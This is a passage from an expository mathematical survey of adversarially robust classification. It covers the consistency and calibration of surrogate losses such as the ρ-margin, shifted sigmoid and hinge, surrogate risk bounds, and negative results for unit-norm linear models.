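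In 2021, Pydi and Jog proved a minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss when the distributions have densities. Frank and Niles-Weed remove this restriction using the ρ-margin loss, which has the same minimal conditional risk as the 0-1 loss.

The 2022 paper also suggests why adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. An attack that attains the maximum is the strongest possible attack on every function that minimises the adversarial surrogate risk, and one such attack works for all the losses. Frank and Niles-Weed infer that adversarial examples may depend more on the data than on the particular network. This explanation applies only to networks whose adversarial risk is close to the minimum, and the paper does not show how to compute the optimal attacks.

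### What a minimising sequence must satisfy

Fix an attack that attains the maximum for φ. Let x′ be the point to which it moves x, and η* the probability of label +1 at a point of the moved data. Suppose that the adversarial surrogate risk of f_n exceeds the minimum by e_n, where e_n tends to zero. Then

minimum + e_n = adversarial surrogate risk of f_n
≥ ordinary surrogate risk of f_n on the moved data
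≥ minimum.

The last inequality holds because the minimum equals the average of C_φ*(η*), and no function can have a risk below that average on the moved data. All the quantities in the chain are therefore within e_n of each other, which gives two conditions.

- **Score condition:** on the moved data, the average of C_φ(η*, f_n) − C_φ*(η*) is at most e_n, so the scores of f_n are nearly optimal at most points.
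- **Attack condition:** the largest loss in the ball around x exceeds the loss at x′ by at most e_n on average, so the fixed attack is nearly the worst possible for f_n.

In optimisation, conditions of this kind are called complementary slackness. They usually describe exact minimisers, but consistency concerns sequences, so Frank and Niles-Weed use an approximate version.

The same two conditions can be stated for the 0-1 loss. The first is that the error of f_n on the moved data tends to the average of min(η*, 1 − η*). The second is that the real adversary's advantage over the fixed attack, measured in errors, tends to zero. If both hold, the adversarial error of f_n tends to the same average. By the easy half of the minimax theorem, this average is at most the smallest possible adversarial error, so the adversarial error of f_n tends to that smallest value. It remains to show that the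 conditions for φ imply those for the 0-1 loss.

The score condition carries over because f_n minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data, and any loss that satisfies the condition at one half is consistent in ordinary classification.

The attack condition does not carry over as easily, because the 0-1 loss jumps at zero. In the ball example with the hinge loss, f₁₀₀ gives a score of 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else. The fixed attack leaves every input in place, and almost every input with label −1 has a hinge loss of 0.99. The real adversary can move such an input to the centre. This turns a correct prediction into an error, but raises the hinge loss only to 1.01 because both scores are close to zero.

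### Scores near zero are never nearly optimal

The condition at one half rules out scores like these. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that it provides two positive numbers, c and δ, with φ(c) < φ(0), such that

C_φ(η, α) ≥ C_φ*(η) + δ

for every score α in [−c, c] and every η. However likely the two labels are, a score in this interval costs at least δ more than the best score.

The proof starts with the case η = 1/2. Let a be the smallest non-negative score that minimises (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, with a = ∞ allowed. Under the condition, zero is not a minimiser, so a is positive. The average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is then below φ(0), and φ(−a) is at least φ(0), so φ(a) must be below φ(0).

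For other values of η, split the conditional risk into two parts:

C_φ(η, α) = (η − 1/2)(φ(α) − φ(−α)) + (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2.

Suppose η > 1/2. Among scores α from −a to a, the last term is smallest only at −a and a. The other term never increases with α and is lower at a than at −a. Their sum is therefore smallest only at a, so no score strictly between −a and a is optimal. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric.

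To turn this into a uniform gap, let c be the largest score at which φ is at least halfway between φ(a) and φ(0). Then 0 < c < a. The excess C_φ(η, α) − C_φ*(η) is continuous and positive for all α in [−c, c] and η in [0, 1]. This set of pairs is closed and bounded, so the excess has a positive minimum δ.

For the ρ-margin loss, a = ρ, c = ρ/2 and δ = 1/4. For the shifted sigmoid, a is infinite. With τ = 1, c is about 1.55 and δ about 0.15, and with τ = 0.2, c is about 1.17 and δ about 0.04. A small shift still satisfies the theorem but leaves a much smaller gap. The hinge loss has no such interval, because every score from −1 to 1 is optimal at η = 1/2.

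### Getting past the jump

The average excess on the moved data is at most e_n by the score condition. Scores in [−c, c] have an excess of at least δ, so f_n can give such scores to at most a fraction e_n/δ of the moved data, and this fraction tends to zero.

Suppose an input x has label +1 and some point in its ball has a score of zero or less, so the real adversary can cause an error. Since φ never increases, the largest loss in the ball is at least φ(0). By the attack condition, the loss at x′ is usually close to this largest loss. If they differ by less than φ(0) − φ(c), the loss at x′ is greater than φ(c), so the score at x′ is below c. Scores between −c and c are rare, so the score at x′ is almost always below −c, and the fixed attack also causes an error. The same argument with the signs reversed covers label −1.

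The real adversary therefore has almost no advantage over the fixed attack in the limit. This is the missing condition for the 0-1 loss, so the proof is complete.

Suppose a function's surrogate risk under the ρ-margin loss is 0.01 above the minimum. Then at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of the moved data have scores between −ρ/2 and ρ/2, and the gap in the attack condition is at least 1/2 for at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of inputs. So the real adversary can succeed where the fixed attack fails on at most 4% + 2% = 6% of inputs.

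The argument restricts scores only at the points to which the fixed attack moves inputs. This is less than Meunier and colleagues expected, and their stronger claim about scores throughout the neighbourhood is false in general. The example with inputs 0 and 1 gives a counterexample when every point up to 0.6 has score n and every point beyond it has score 0. With the shifted sigmoid, the risk tends to its minimum of 1/2 as n grows. The zero scores don't affect the risk, because the adversary can move the input at 1 to 0.5, where its loss is already close to 1. These scores stay at zero although they are within ε of the data, and the adversarial error is still the smallest possible.

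The proof also shows on which distributions convex losses can fail to be consistent. For a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification, a score of zero can be optimal only at η = 1/2. Frank restates a result that connects this to the earlier uniqueness criterion. For distributions with a density, all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack for the 0-1 loss puts zero probability on points with η* = 1/2.

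This explains the earlier example with two Gaussians of equal variance. When ε is less than half the distance between the means, the optimal attack moves the classes closer together, but they remain distinct. Both labels are equally likely only at the midpoint, which has probability zero. For larger ε, the classes can coincide, and then η* = 1/2 everywhere.

### What each assumption does

The theorem makes no assumption about the data distribution. Its assumptions about the loss enter at different points.

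| Assumption on φ | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Non-negative | In the minimax theorem, to keep all risks well defined |
| Tends to 0 for large margins | In the minimax theorem and the lemma on scores near zero, where the best score may be infinite |
| Non-increasing | In the minimax theorem, in the lemma, and in the last step, where a score of zero or less implies a loss of at least φ(0) |
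| Continuous | In the lemma, to find c and δ, and in the ball example, where φ(−1/n) must tend to φ(0) |

Non-negativity follows from two of the other assumptions, since a non-increasing function that tends to zero cannot be negative. Frank therefore leaves it out when restating the theorem.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than the original minimax theorem needs. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that theorem for lower semi-continuous losses, which may jump as long as the loss takes the lower value at each jump. But the theorem allows infinite scores. To restrict it to finite scores, they cut off scores at −N and N and use continuity to show that the risk tends to its original value as N grows.

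Frank and Niles-Weed remark that the technique extends to perturbation sets other than balls, provided that similar minimax and existence theorems hold for them.

The proof also assumes that the learner can choose any measurable function. The minimax formula uses C_φ*(η′), the smallest conditional risk over all scores, separately at each moved point. A linear model cannot choose its scores independently at different points, so the argument does not apply to it.

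### Why the loss need not depend on ε

The perturbation radius ε is a distance between inputs, while ρ and τ are measured in units of the score. If every measurable function is available, these two scales are unrelated, because a function can change from −1,000 to 1,000 between two arbitrarily close points.

As shown earlier, changing the width of the ρ-margin loss is equivalent to rescaling the scores, which does not change any predicted label. A larger ε therefore does not require a larger ρ.

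Rescaling has a slightly different effect on the shifted sigmoid. Multiplying the scores by s > 0 turns the loss into

1/(1 + e^(sα − τ)) = 1/(1 + e^(s(α − τ/s))),

which is s times as steep and has a shift of τ/s. Even a very small shift is thus equivalent to a large one on a flatter sigmoid. Rescaling cannot change the loss at a score of zero, so τ still affects the size of the gap φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2). But any positive τ makes the gap positive, whatever ε is.

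This freedom disappears when the model limits how fast scores can change. Suppose inputs 0 and 1 have labels −1 and +1, and ε = 0.3. A function that jumps from −ρ to ρ at 0.5 has zero ρ-margin loss under attack, however large ρ is. If the slope is fixed at 1, the linear function x − 0.5 has a smallest margin of 0.2 in each ball, so its loss is zero only if ρ is at most 0.2. At ε = 0.4, ρ must be at most 0.1.

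## How surrogate error bounds adversarial error

Consistency is a statement about limits. It does not determine how small the excess surrogate risk must be for the excess adversarial error to be small. Training stops at one function with some positive excess. A guarantee for that function needs a surrogate risk bound, an inequality of the form

excess adversarial error of f ≤ G(excess surrogate risk of f),

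which holds for every f, where G is a fixed increasing function that tends to zero at zero.

The shape of G matters because, as Frank and Niles-Weed point out, if G were logarithmic, a modest reduction in the error could require an exponentially large reduction in the surrogate risk. In ordinary classification, Bartlett and colleagues found that G(z) = z for the hinge loss and √z for its square. A surrogate excess of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.0001 with the hinge and at most 0.01 with the squared hinge. Frank cites a 2021 result by Frongillo and Waggoner that Lipschitz, locally strictly convex losses, such as the logistic loss, cannot have a bound better than a square root.

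Under attack, the hinge loss has no such G that holds for every distribution. In the ball example, f_n has excess hinge risk 1/n but excess error 1/2 for every n.

### A short proof for the ρ-margin loss

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove the simplest bound one could hope for:

excess adversarial error of f ≤ excess adversarial ρ-margin risk of f,

for every distribution, every ε and every measurable f. The proof needs two facts.

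The adversarial error of f is at most its surrogate risk, because the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss.

The second fact is that the smallest surrogate risk equals the smallest adversarial error. For this loss, we can prove it by giving any classifier the score ρ wherever it predicts +1 and −ρ wherever it predicts −1. The loss is then 0 at a correct prediction and 1 at a wrong one, so the classifier's surrogate risk equals its adversarial error. The smallest surrogate risk is therefore no larger than the smallest adversarial error, and by the first fact it is no smaller.

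Together these give

adversarial error of f − smallest adversarial error
= adversarial error of f − smallest surrogate risk
≤ surrogate risk of f − smallest surrogate risk.

Frank and Niles-Weed derive the second fact from the minimax theorems instead. The direct construction avoids duality but requires a function that can jump between −ρ and ρ.

The constant 1 is the best possible, because if every label is +1, the function that equals −ρ everywhere has an excess of 1 in both the error and the surrogate risk. The same proof works for the ramp shifted by 1 or more and for the clipped squared loss of Bao and colleagues, since both equal 1 at scores up to zero and reach 0 at some higher score.

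For the shifted sigmoid the first fact fails. Dividing the loss by φ(0) repairs it, but also raises the smallest surrogate risk above the smallest error. What survives is a bound with a remainder:

excess adversarial error ≤ (excess surrogate risk)/φ(0) + e^(−τ) × (smallest adversarial error).

The remainder does not shrink as training improves, so this inequality alone does not prove consistency. The remainder is zero when some classifier has zero adversarial error. Frank proves that in this case the inequality holds with constant 1/φ(0) for every continuous, non-increasing loss φ, convex or not, that tends to zero for large margins and has φ(0) > 0.

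### A linear bound for every consistent loss

Write g for the gap φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2), which is positive exactly when φ is adversarially consistent. In ordinary classification, a result of Bartlett and colleagues gives

excess error ≤ (1/g) × excess surrogate risk.

To see where 1/g comes from, take a point with η > 1/2 and a score of zero or less, which adds 2η − 1 to the error. The lowest expected loss that such a score can have is a concave function of η. It equals C_φ*(1/2) at η = 1/2 and φ(0) at η = 1, so in between it is at least

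(2η − 1)φ(0) + (2 − 2η)C_φ*(1/2).

The optimum C_φ*(η) is at most C_φ*(1/2), and subtracting it shows that the surrogate excess at the point is at least (2η − 1)g. Dividing by g gives the bound.

For the ρ-margin loss, g = 1/2, so the constant is 2, twice what the short proof gives. The short proof also covers ordinary classification, as the case ε = 0. The extra factor of two comes from replacing C_φ*(η) with the larger C_φ*(1/2). For the ρ-margin loss, C_φ*(η) = 1 − η, and keeping this value gives a lower bound of 2η − 1 on the surrogate excess, which restores the constant 1.

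Frank extends the linear bound to the adversarial setting. For every adversarially consistent loss, every distribution and every ε,

excess adversarial error ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) × (1/g) × excess adversarial surrogate risk.

The extra factor (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.618. Like the consistency proof, the proof starts with a fixed attack that is optimal for φ. Frank shows that this attack is also optimal for the 0-1 loss. The excess adversarial error is then the excess error on the data moved by this attack plus the additional errors that the real adversary causes. The excess surrogate risk is likewise the excess surrogate risk on the moved data plus the gap between the loss under the fixed attack and the largest loss in the ball.

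Consider an input x with label +1 that the fixed attack moves to x′. If the real adversary and the fixed attack both succeed or both fail at x, only the error on the moved data counts, and the ordinary bound with constant 1/g applies. Otherwise the real adversary succeeds and the fixed attack fails, so the score at x′ is positive. Choose a fraction t between 0 and 1 and a score b with φ(b) = φ(0) − tg.

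- If the score at x′ is at least b, the loss there is at most φ(b), while the largest loss in the ball is at least φ(0). The attack falls short by at least tg, so a constant of 1/(tg) covers the additional error.
- If the score at x′ is below b, both φ(f(x′)) and φ(−f(x′)) are at least φ(b). The expected loss at x′ is then at least (1 − t)g above its minimum. This excess must cover the additional error and the excess error on the moved data, which takes a constant of 1/((1 − t)g) + 1/g.

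The two constants are equal when 1/t = 1 + 1/(1 − t). The solution is t = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382, and its reciprocal is (3 + √5)/2. The argument for labels of −1 is the same with the signs reversed.

### How close the constant is to the best possible

Frank's theorem gives a constant of about 5.24 for the ρ-margin loss, although the true constant is 1. Frank notes that the factor (3 + √5)/2 may be too large and leaves the best value as an open question.

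The ball example shows that the constant in a linear bound cannot be below 0.5/g, because as n grows, the surrogate excess of f_n tends to g while its excess error stays at 1/2. The best constant for every adversarially consistent loss therefore lies between 0.5/g and 2.618/g, and the ρ-margin loss attains the lower value.

The dependence on 1/g is therefore real, and it comes from the adversary. The shifted sigmoid's constant must grow without limit under attack as the shift tends to zero, whereas in ordinary classification, keeping C_φ*(η) in the calculation above gives a constant of 1/φ(0), which is below 2 however small the shift is.

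### From a surrogate excess of 0.02

Suppose the smallest attainable adversarial error is 10%, and training has produced a function whose adversarial surrogate risk is 0.02 above the minimum.

If the surrogate is the ρ-margin loss, the adversarial error is at most 12% for any ρ. Frank's general theorem gives a weaker bound of 20.5% for the same loss.

For the sigmoid shifted by 1, g is about 0.231 and the constant is 2.618/0.231, or about 11.3. The excess error is then at most 0.227, so the adversarial error is at most 32.7%. The bound with a remainder is tighter here because the smallest error is low. It limits the excess error to 0.02/0.731 + 0.368 × 0.10, or about 0.064, and so the adversarial error to 16.4%. Neither bound could be lowered to 12% for every distribution, because if 8.7% of the data follow the ball example and the function is nearly optimal on the rest, a surrogate excess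 of about 0.02 corresponds to an excess error of about 4.3 percentage points.

If the surrogate is the hinge loss, an excess of 0.02 guarantees nothing about adversarial error without some knowledge of the distribution. In the ball example, f₅₀ has this excess, and the adversary can make it err on every input.

All three losses fall to 0 and are near 1 around a score of zero, so differences in scale don't explain the result of the comparison. However, the comparison assumes that an excess of 0.02 is equally easy to reach with each loss, which may not be true.

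### Bounds for convex losses under a noise condition

A convex loss has g = 0, so a bound for it must use the distribution. Frank considers the moved data under an optimal attack for φ and assumes that the probability η* of label +1 stays at least κ away from one half at almost every point. For unmoved data this is Massart's noise condition, a standard assumption in learning theory. The linear bound then holds with g replaced by

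φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2 − κ),

which is positive for any loss that is consistent in ordinary classification, provided κ > 0. For the hinge loss it equals 2κ, so the constant is about 1.31/κ.

In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie on two intervals of length 1, one on each side of zero and each at distance δ from it. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. When ε is at most δ, leaving every input in place is an optimal attack, so κ = 1/4. The constant is then about 5.24 for the hinge loss and about 20 for the logistic loss.

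The condition applies to the moved data, so it can fail even when each input in the original data has only one possible label. This happens in the earlier example with inputs at 0 and 1, where every optimal attack with ε = 0.6 produces η* = 1/2 everywhere. Apart from the case of zero adversarial error, it is an open question which properties of the original data guarantee the condition.

Frank also proves a weaker bound for data with a density when the adversarial Bayes classifiers are all equivalent up to degeneracy, even if η* comes arbitrarily close to one half. Let H(u) be the smallest concave function that is never below the share of moved data with η* within u of one half. For the hinge loss and a small surrogate excess z, the excess adversarial error is at most

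z + 6√(2e H(z/6) ln(1/(2H(z/6)))).

For two Gaussians with equal variances whose means are more than 2ε apart but not too far apart, H is roughly proportional to u near zero, so the bound shrinks like √(z ln(1/z)), which is slower than linear. Scores near zero add only about 2u to the hinge loss at points where η* is u away from one half. Giving such scores to all points where η* is within u of one half therefore adds a total roughly proportional to u², but exposes a share of the data roughly proportional to u to attack, which accounts for the square root. The bound worsens as 2ε approaches the distance between the means and fails when 2ε equals that distance. Frank attributes the factor of 6 to the proof technique.

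Convex losses can also work if the learner may choose the threshold that turns scores into labels, instead of fixing it at zero. Frank mentions a 2023 bound by Li and Telgarsky for this setting. In the ball example, any threshold above 1/n makes f_n predict the same label everywhere, which is optimal.

### What the bounds leave out

All these bounds concern risks under the true distribution, but training uses only a finite sample. A low surrogate loss on that sample helps only if the average loss over the distribution is also low. For ordinary classification, Mahdavi and colleagues observed in 2014 that convex losses that need few samples typically have poor surrogate risk bounds. Frank notes that nobody has studied this trade-off for adversarially robust classification.

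Imperfect optimisation also adds to the surrogate excess. Gradient descent on a non-convex loss can stop far above the minimum, where the bound still holds but may be useless. For the sigmoid shifted by 1, Frank's general bound is uninformative once the surrogate excess passes about 0.09, because the bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible excess error. The surrogate risk is also difficult to compute, because it requires the largest loss in each ball. An attack that misses the worst point underestimates that loss, and the bound does not apply to the underestimate.

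The bounds do not determine which of two functions has the smaller error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that, in general, consistency does not guarantee that a function with a smaller surrogate risk has a smaller error. Suppose every label is +1 and ρ = 1. A function that gives every input a score of 0.1 has a ρ-margin risk of 0.9 and makes no errors. A function that scores 1 around 60% of the inputs and −1 around the other 40%, which lie far from the first group, has a lower risk of 0.4 but an error rate of 40%.

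Finally, the bounds measure excess against the best of all measurable functions. If the chosen model cannot come within 0.3 of the smallest ρ-margin risk, the theorem cannot guarantee an excess error below 0.3, however well training goes. Measuring excess against the best function in the model's own family would remove this term, but requires a different theorem. Zhong's negative result for convex losses and the unshifted sigmoid concerns bounds of this second kind. For these losses, any such bound must allow an excess error of at least 1/2 even when the surrogate excess is zero.

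## Linear models and networks of bounded norm

The scale of the scores matters when we compare a classifier with the best function in its own family. The width ρ of the ρ-margin loss makes no difference if the learner can rescale scores freely, but the learner cannot rescale a linear model whose weight vector must have length 1. Moving an input by ε changes such a model's score by at most ε, and whether a loss is calibrated can depend on how its shift or width compares with ε.

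### The adversarial loss of a unit-norm linear model

Bao and colleagues study the functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1 and no intercept. Inputs lie in the unit ball, and perturbations have Euclidean length at most ε, where ε < 1. The margin y f(x) is then the distance from x to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if x is on the wrong side. The adversary does best by moving x straight towards the boundary, which lowers the margin by ε. If a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, the adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 exactly when

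y f(x) ≤ ε.

For these models the adversarial loss depends only on the score at x. Bao and colleagues therefore use the plain loss φ(y f(x)) as the surrogate, with no supremum. Taking the supremum would give φ(y f(x) − ε), which is φ shifted right by ε, so a theorem about plain losses also covers supremum-based losses.

If the label is +1 with probability η, a score above ε has an expected adversarial loss of 1 − η, and a score below −ε has an expected loss of η. Any score from −ε to ε, which we call vulnerable, has an expected loss of 1 because the adversary can make it wrong whichever label occurs. In two or more dimensions, the scores available at x range from −‖x‖ to ‖x‖. If ‖x‖ ≤ ε, they are all vulnerable, so every surrogate is trivially calibrated at x.

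### The corrected calibration theorem

Write S(α) = φ(α) + φ(−α), which is twice the conditional risk at η = 1/2. Bao and colleagues assume that φ is bounded, continuous and non-increasing, and that φ(−α) > φ(α) for α in (ε, 1]. They also assume that the conditional risk C_φ(η, α) is quasiconcave in α for every η. This means that between any two scores the risk never falls below the lower of its values at those two scores, so its minimum over an interval is always at an end. Under these assumptions, φ is calibrated for unit-norm linear models if and only if

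S(ε) > S(α) for every α in (ε, 1].

Because of quasiconcavity, the proof need only compare endpoints. For an input with ‖x‖ > ε at η = 1/2, the surrogate risk is lowest at ±ε among vulnerable scores and at ±‖x‖ among all scores, so calibration requires S(ε) > S(‖x‖). The condition follows because ‖x‖ can take any value above ε up to 1.

At η > 1/2, the scores to avoid run from −‖x‖ to ε, and both ends of this interval cost more than ‖x‖. The extra cost at −‖x‖ is (2η − 1)(φ(−‖x‖) − φ(‖x‖)), which is positive by assumption. The extra cost at ε is

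η(φ(ε) − φ(‖x‖)) − (1 − η)(φ(−‖x‖) − φ(−ε)).

This is positive at η = 1/2 and does not decrease as η grows, because φ never increases. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric.

The condition at one half requires S to be larger at a score of zero than at some other score. Here S must be larger at the edge of the vulnerable range than at every score beyond it. Convex losses fail again, because S is then convex and symmetric, and so smallest at zero.

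The next table applies the theorem to the three losses. The last column follows from moving each loss to the right by ε.

| Loss | Plain surrogate calibrated when | Supremum-based surrogate calibrated when |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp shifted by τ | 1 − ε < τ < 1 + ε | 1 − 2ε < τ < 1 |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ | τ > 0 | τ > −ε |
| ρ-margin | ρ > ε | any ρ > 0 |

For the ramp with τ < 1, S equals 1 + τ for scores up to 1 − τ and then falls. It must start falling by ε, which gives the lower limit on τ. The upper limit exists because a ramp shifted by more than 1 + ε still equals 1 at some scores above ε. The theorem's inequality also holds at the two limits, although Bao and colleagues exclude them from the stated range. At ε = 0.1, the plain ramp needs a shift between 0.9 and 1.1. A shift of 0.2 meets the condition at one half but fails here. For example, when η = 1/2, all available scores at an input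 of norm 0.5 have the same expected loss.

For the sigmoid,

S(α) = 1 + sinh τ/(cosh τ + cosh α),

which decreases as α grows from zero for every τ > 0. The decrease can be very small. With τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the expected loss at η = 1/2 is 0.550 at a score of ε and 0.539 at a score of 1. For the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, it falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

For the plain ρ-margin loss, S(α) is 2 − α/ρ up to α = ρ and 1 beyond. If ρ ≤ ε, the loss is zero at a margin of ε, where the adversary still succeeds. Taking the supremum removes the need for ρ > ε, because it makes the loss equal to 1 at every margin up to ε.

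### What the corrigendum changed

In their original paper, Bao and colleagues defined the smallest conditional risk as an infimum over both the function and the input. Ingo Steinwart's standard definition fixes the input and varies only the function. The difference matters for unit-norm models because an input close to the origin cannot receive a large score.

Under the original definition, the condition was S(ε) > S(1), and the admissible shifts for the ramp were 0 < τ < 2. At τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, S(ε) = 1.2 and S(1) = 1.1, so the ramp satisfied the condition. But the input of norm 0.5 cannot receive a score of 1, so the comparison is irrelevant for that input. The correction changes the range for the clipped squared loss from 0 ≤ τ < 1 to 0 ≤ τ ≤ ε, although some small shifts to the left also work. The range for the sigmoid did not change.

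The corrigendum also strengthens the quasiconcavity assumption. The original theorem required quasiconcavity only at η = 1/2, and a faulty lemma extended it to other values of η. Bao and colleagues now give a bounded loss whose conditional risk is quasiconcave at η = 1/2 but not at η = 0.6. Awasthi and colleagues proved the corrected theorem independently.

The corrigendum adds a result on convex losses when η stays away from one half. If |2η − 1| ≥ ξ at almost every input, then the hinge loss with any shift τ ≥ 0 is calibrated for every ξ > 0. The loss is linear on scores α between −1 and 1, so its conditional risk is 1 + τ − (2η − 1)α, and the largest available score minimizes this risk whenever η > 1/2.

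The logistic loss requires ξ > tanh(ε/2) because its best unrestricted score, ln(η/(1 − η)), must exceed ε to be safe. At ε = 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above about 0.525. These calibration results do not imply consistency for linear models.

### Adding an intercept and a nonlinearity

Awasthi and colleagues extend the theorem to generalised linear models, f(x) = g(w·x) + b, where g is continuous and non-decreasing, ‖w‖ = 1 and |b| ≤ B. They assume that the intercept can outweigh g at every point the adversary can reach, meaning that g(1 + ε) < B and g(−1 − ε) > −B. At an input of norm t, the scores then range from g(−t) − B to g(t) + B. They also assume that g(t) + g(−t) ≥ 0 and φ(B − g(−t)) < φ(g(−t) − B).

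If φ is bounded, continuous and non-increasing with quasiconcave conditional risk, it is calibrated exactly when, for every t from 0 to 1,

S(B − g(−t)) = S(B + g(t)), and
S(A₋) and S(A₊) are both greater than S(B − g(−t)).

Here A₊ is the largest value of g(s) − g(s − ε) and A₋ the smallest value of g(s) − g(s + ε), over all s between −t and t. These are the highest and lowest scores at x that a function can have while taking both signs, or the value zero, within the ball. The inequality gives such scores a larger S than the extreme scores. The equality is needed because the extreme scores may lie at different distances from zero. If the positive extreme were farther from zero and had a lower S, minimizing the surrogate would still select it when η is slightly below 1/2, where the correct label is −1.

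The simplest neural example uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), g(s) = max(0, s). The family consists of a single unit plus an intercept, with B > 1 + ε. The two conditions become

S constant from B to B + 1, and S(ε) > S(B).

The plain ρ-margin loss satisfies these conditions exactly when ε < ρ ≤ B. The shifted sigmoid never does, because its S is not constant over any interval. For the ramp, the conditions reduce to 0 < τ ≤ B − 1, so a shift of τ = 0.2 is enough when B ≥ 1.2. The same shift failed at ε = 0.1 for linear models without an intercept, but here the intercept can raise the score of every input to a level where the ramp is flat.

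Only the supremum-based ρ-margin loss has a calibration theorem without such case-by-case conditions. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it is calibrated, for every ρ, on any symmetric family, meaning one that contains −f whenever it contains f. Such families include multi-layer networks with bounded weights. Convex losses, with or without the supremum, are not calibrated for linear models, these networks or the ReLU family above.

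### No consistent loss for unit-norm linear models

Calibration does not make these losses consistent. Awasthi and colleagues state that, for unit-norm linear models, no continuous margin loss is consistent on all distributions, and neither is any supremum-based surrogate built from a continuous, non-increasing loss.

Their proof places the inputs uniformly on the unit circle. Choose an angle σ between 0 and π. Inputs at angles from σ − π to σ have label +1, and the opposite half of the circle has label −1, except that a quarter of the labels between σ and π are flipped to +1. If ε = cos(σ/2), the weight vector with the smallest adversarial error points at angle σ/2. When the vector rotates through this angle, the surrogate risk changes at the rate

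3(φ(−ε) − φ(ε))/(4π).

Unless φ(−ε) = φ(ε), the rate is not zero, so some nearby classifier has a lower surrogate risk than the most robust one.

The risk of the hinge loss over this family is 1 − w·m, where m is the average of yx, so the best w points in the direction of m. For σ = π/2 (ε ≈ 0.71), that direction is about 8° and has an adversarial error of 52.6%, while the most robust direction is 45°, with an error of 50%. In simulations by Awasthi and colleagues, calibrated ramp and sigmoid losses lead to nearly the same direction as the hinge loss.

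To complete the proof, Awasthi and colleagues let σ vary and conclude that φ would have to be symmetric about zero on [−1, 1]. A symmetric loss does not distinguish between the classifiers when the upper half of the circle has label +1 and the lower half −1. But ε = cos(σ/2) changes with σ, whereas consistency is defined for one fixed ε, so the circle example rules out only losses with φ(−ε) ≠ φ(ε). It does not rule out the supremum-based ρ-margin loss, which equals 1 at both −ε and ε as a function of the unperturbed margin.

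A simpler example for that loss uses inputs on the real line, where the only unit-norm linear models are f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. In this example, 60% of inputs are at 0.2 and 40% are at −1, all with label +1, and ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

| Model | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at −1 | Surrogate risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 40% |
| f(x) = −x | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |

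Minimising the surrogate selects the worse classifier. Under f(x) = x, the inputs at 0.2 are safe, but the attack reduces their margin to 0.1, so their loss is still 0.8. Any ρ below 0.15 corrects the choice for this distribution. With ρ = 0.14, however, minimising the surrogate again selects the worse classifier if the larger group moves from 0.2 to 0.11.

The same construction works for every continuous, non-increasing loss and every ε between 0 and 1. Put slightly more than half of the probability on an input whose norm is barely above ε, and the rest on an input of norm 1 in the opposite direction, all with label +1. Protecting the larger group gives the smaller error, but the surrogate favours the other group if

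φ(−1) − φ(1) > φ(−ε) − φ(ε).

Because φ never increases, the left side is at least as large as the right. The two sides are equal only if φ is constant from −1 to −ε and from ε to 1. In that case S(α) = S(ε) for every α above ε, so φ is not calibrated and therefore not consistent.

### Distributions on which consistency returns

Awasthi and colleagues prove that a calibrated plain loss is consistent for a given distribution if some function in the family has zero adversarial error and some function in the family attains the smallest surrogate risk achievable by any measurable function. For linear models, they weaken the first condition to require only that some linear model has the smallest adversarial error of all measurable functions.

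When the adversarial error can be zero, the plain ρ-margin loss meets the requirement on surrogate risk if a unit-norm linear model separates the classes with a margin of at least ρ. Since calibration also requires ρ > ε, the width must lie between the perturbation radius and the margin of the data. Consistency then follows directly. Any input with a margin of ε or less has a loss of at least 1 − ε/ρ, so

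adversarial error ≤ (surrogate risk)/(1 − ε/ρ).

With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, for example, a surrogate risk of 0.01 limits the adversarial error to 2%.

The shifted sigmoid cannot meet the requirement on separable data. Measurable functions can bring its risk arbitrarily close to zero, but a unit-norm model's scores stay between −1 and 1, where the loss is bounded away from zero. The calibrated ramps have the same problem because they reach zero only at a score of 1 + τ, which the model cannot reach. The theorem gives these losses no guarantee on separable data, but it does not prove that they always fail there.

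A convex loss can succeed under the same separation. The hinge max{0, ρ − α} is at least ρ − ε wherever the margin is at most ε, so when ρ > ε a small risk again means few errors. Awasthi and colleagues give max{0, ε/2 − α} as a counterexample for a narrower hinge. It is zero at a margin of ε/2, so a classifier can have zero surrogate loss and still be open to attack.

The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is consistent for any symmetric family when the family contains a function with zero adversarial error and a function that attains the smallest plain ρ-margin risk of all measurable functions.

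### Why this does not contradict the positive theorem

Awasthi and colleagues prove the negative result only for unit-norm linear models, although their abstract states it for every continuous surrogate in the absence of distributional assumptions. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that many continuous losses, including the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid, are consistent over all measurable functions. The two theorems are compatible because the positive proof relies on choosing each point's score separately. A unit-norm linear model can't do this, since it uses one direction for all inputs and gives small scores to points near its boundary.

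For the supremum-based ρ-margin loss, the obstacle is the fixed norm and not linearity. Suppose that the weight vector may have any length. Multiplying f by a growing constant s leaves its adversarial error unchanged. At an input where the smallest margin in the ball is positive, the ρ-margin loss of sf falls to zero, and elsewhere it stays at 1. The surrogate risk of sf therefore approaches the adversarial error of f, so the smallest surrogate risk over all linear models equals the smallest adversarial error. As in the short proof over all measurable functions, it follows that

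excess adversarial error ≤ excess surrogate risk,

where both excesses are relative to the best linear model. The loss is then consistent for linear models on every distribution. The argument works for any family of continuous functions that allows unlimited rescaling.

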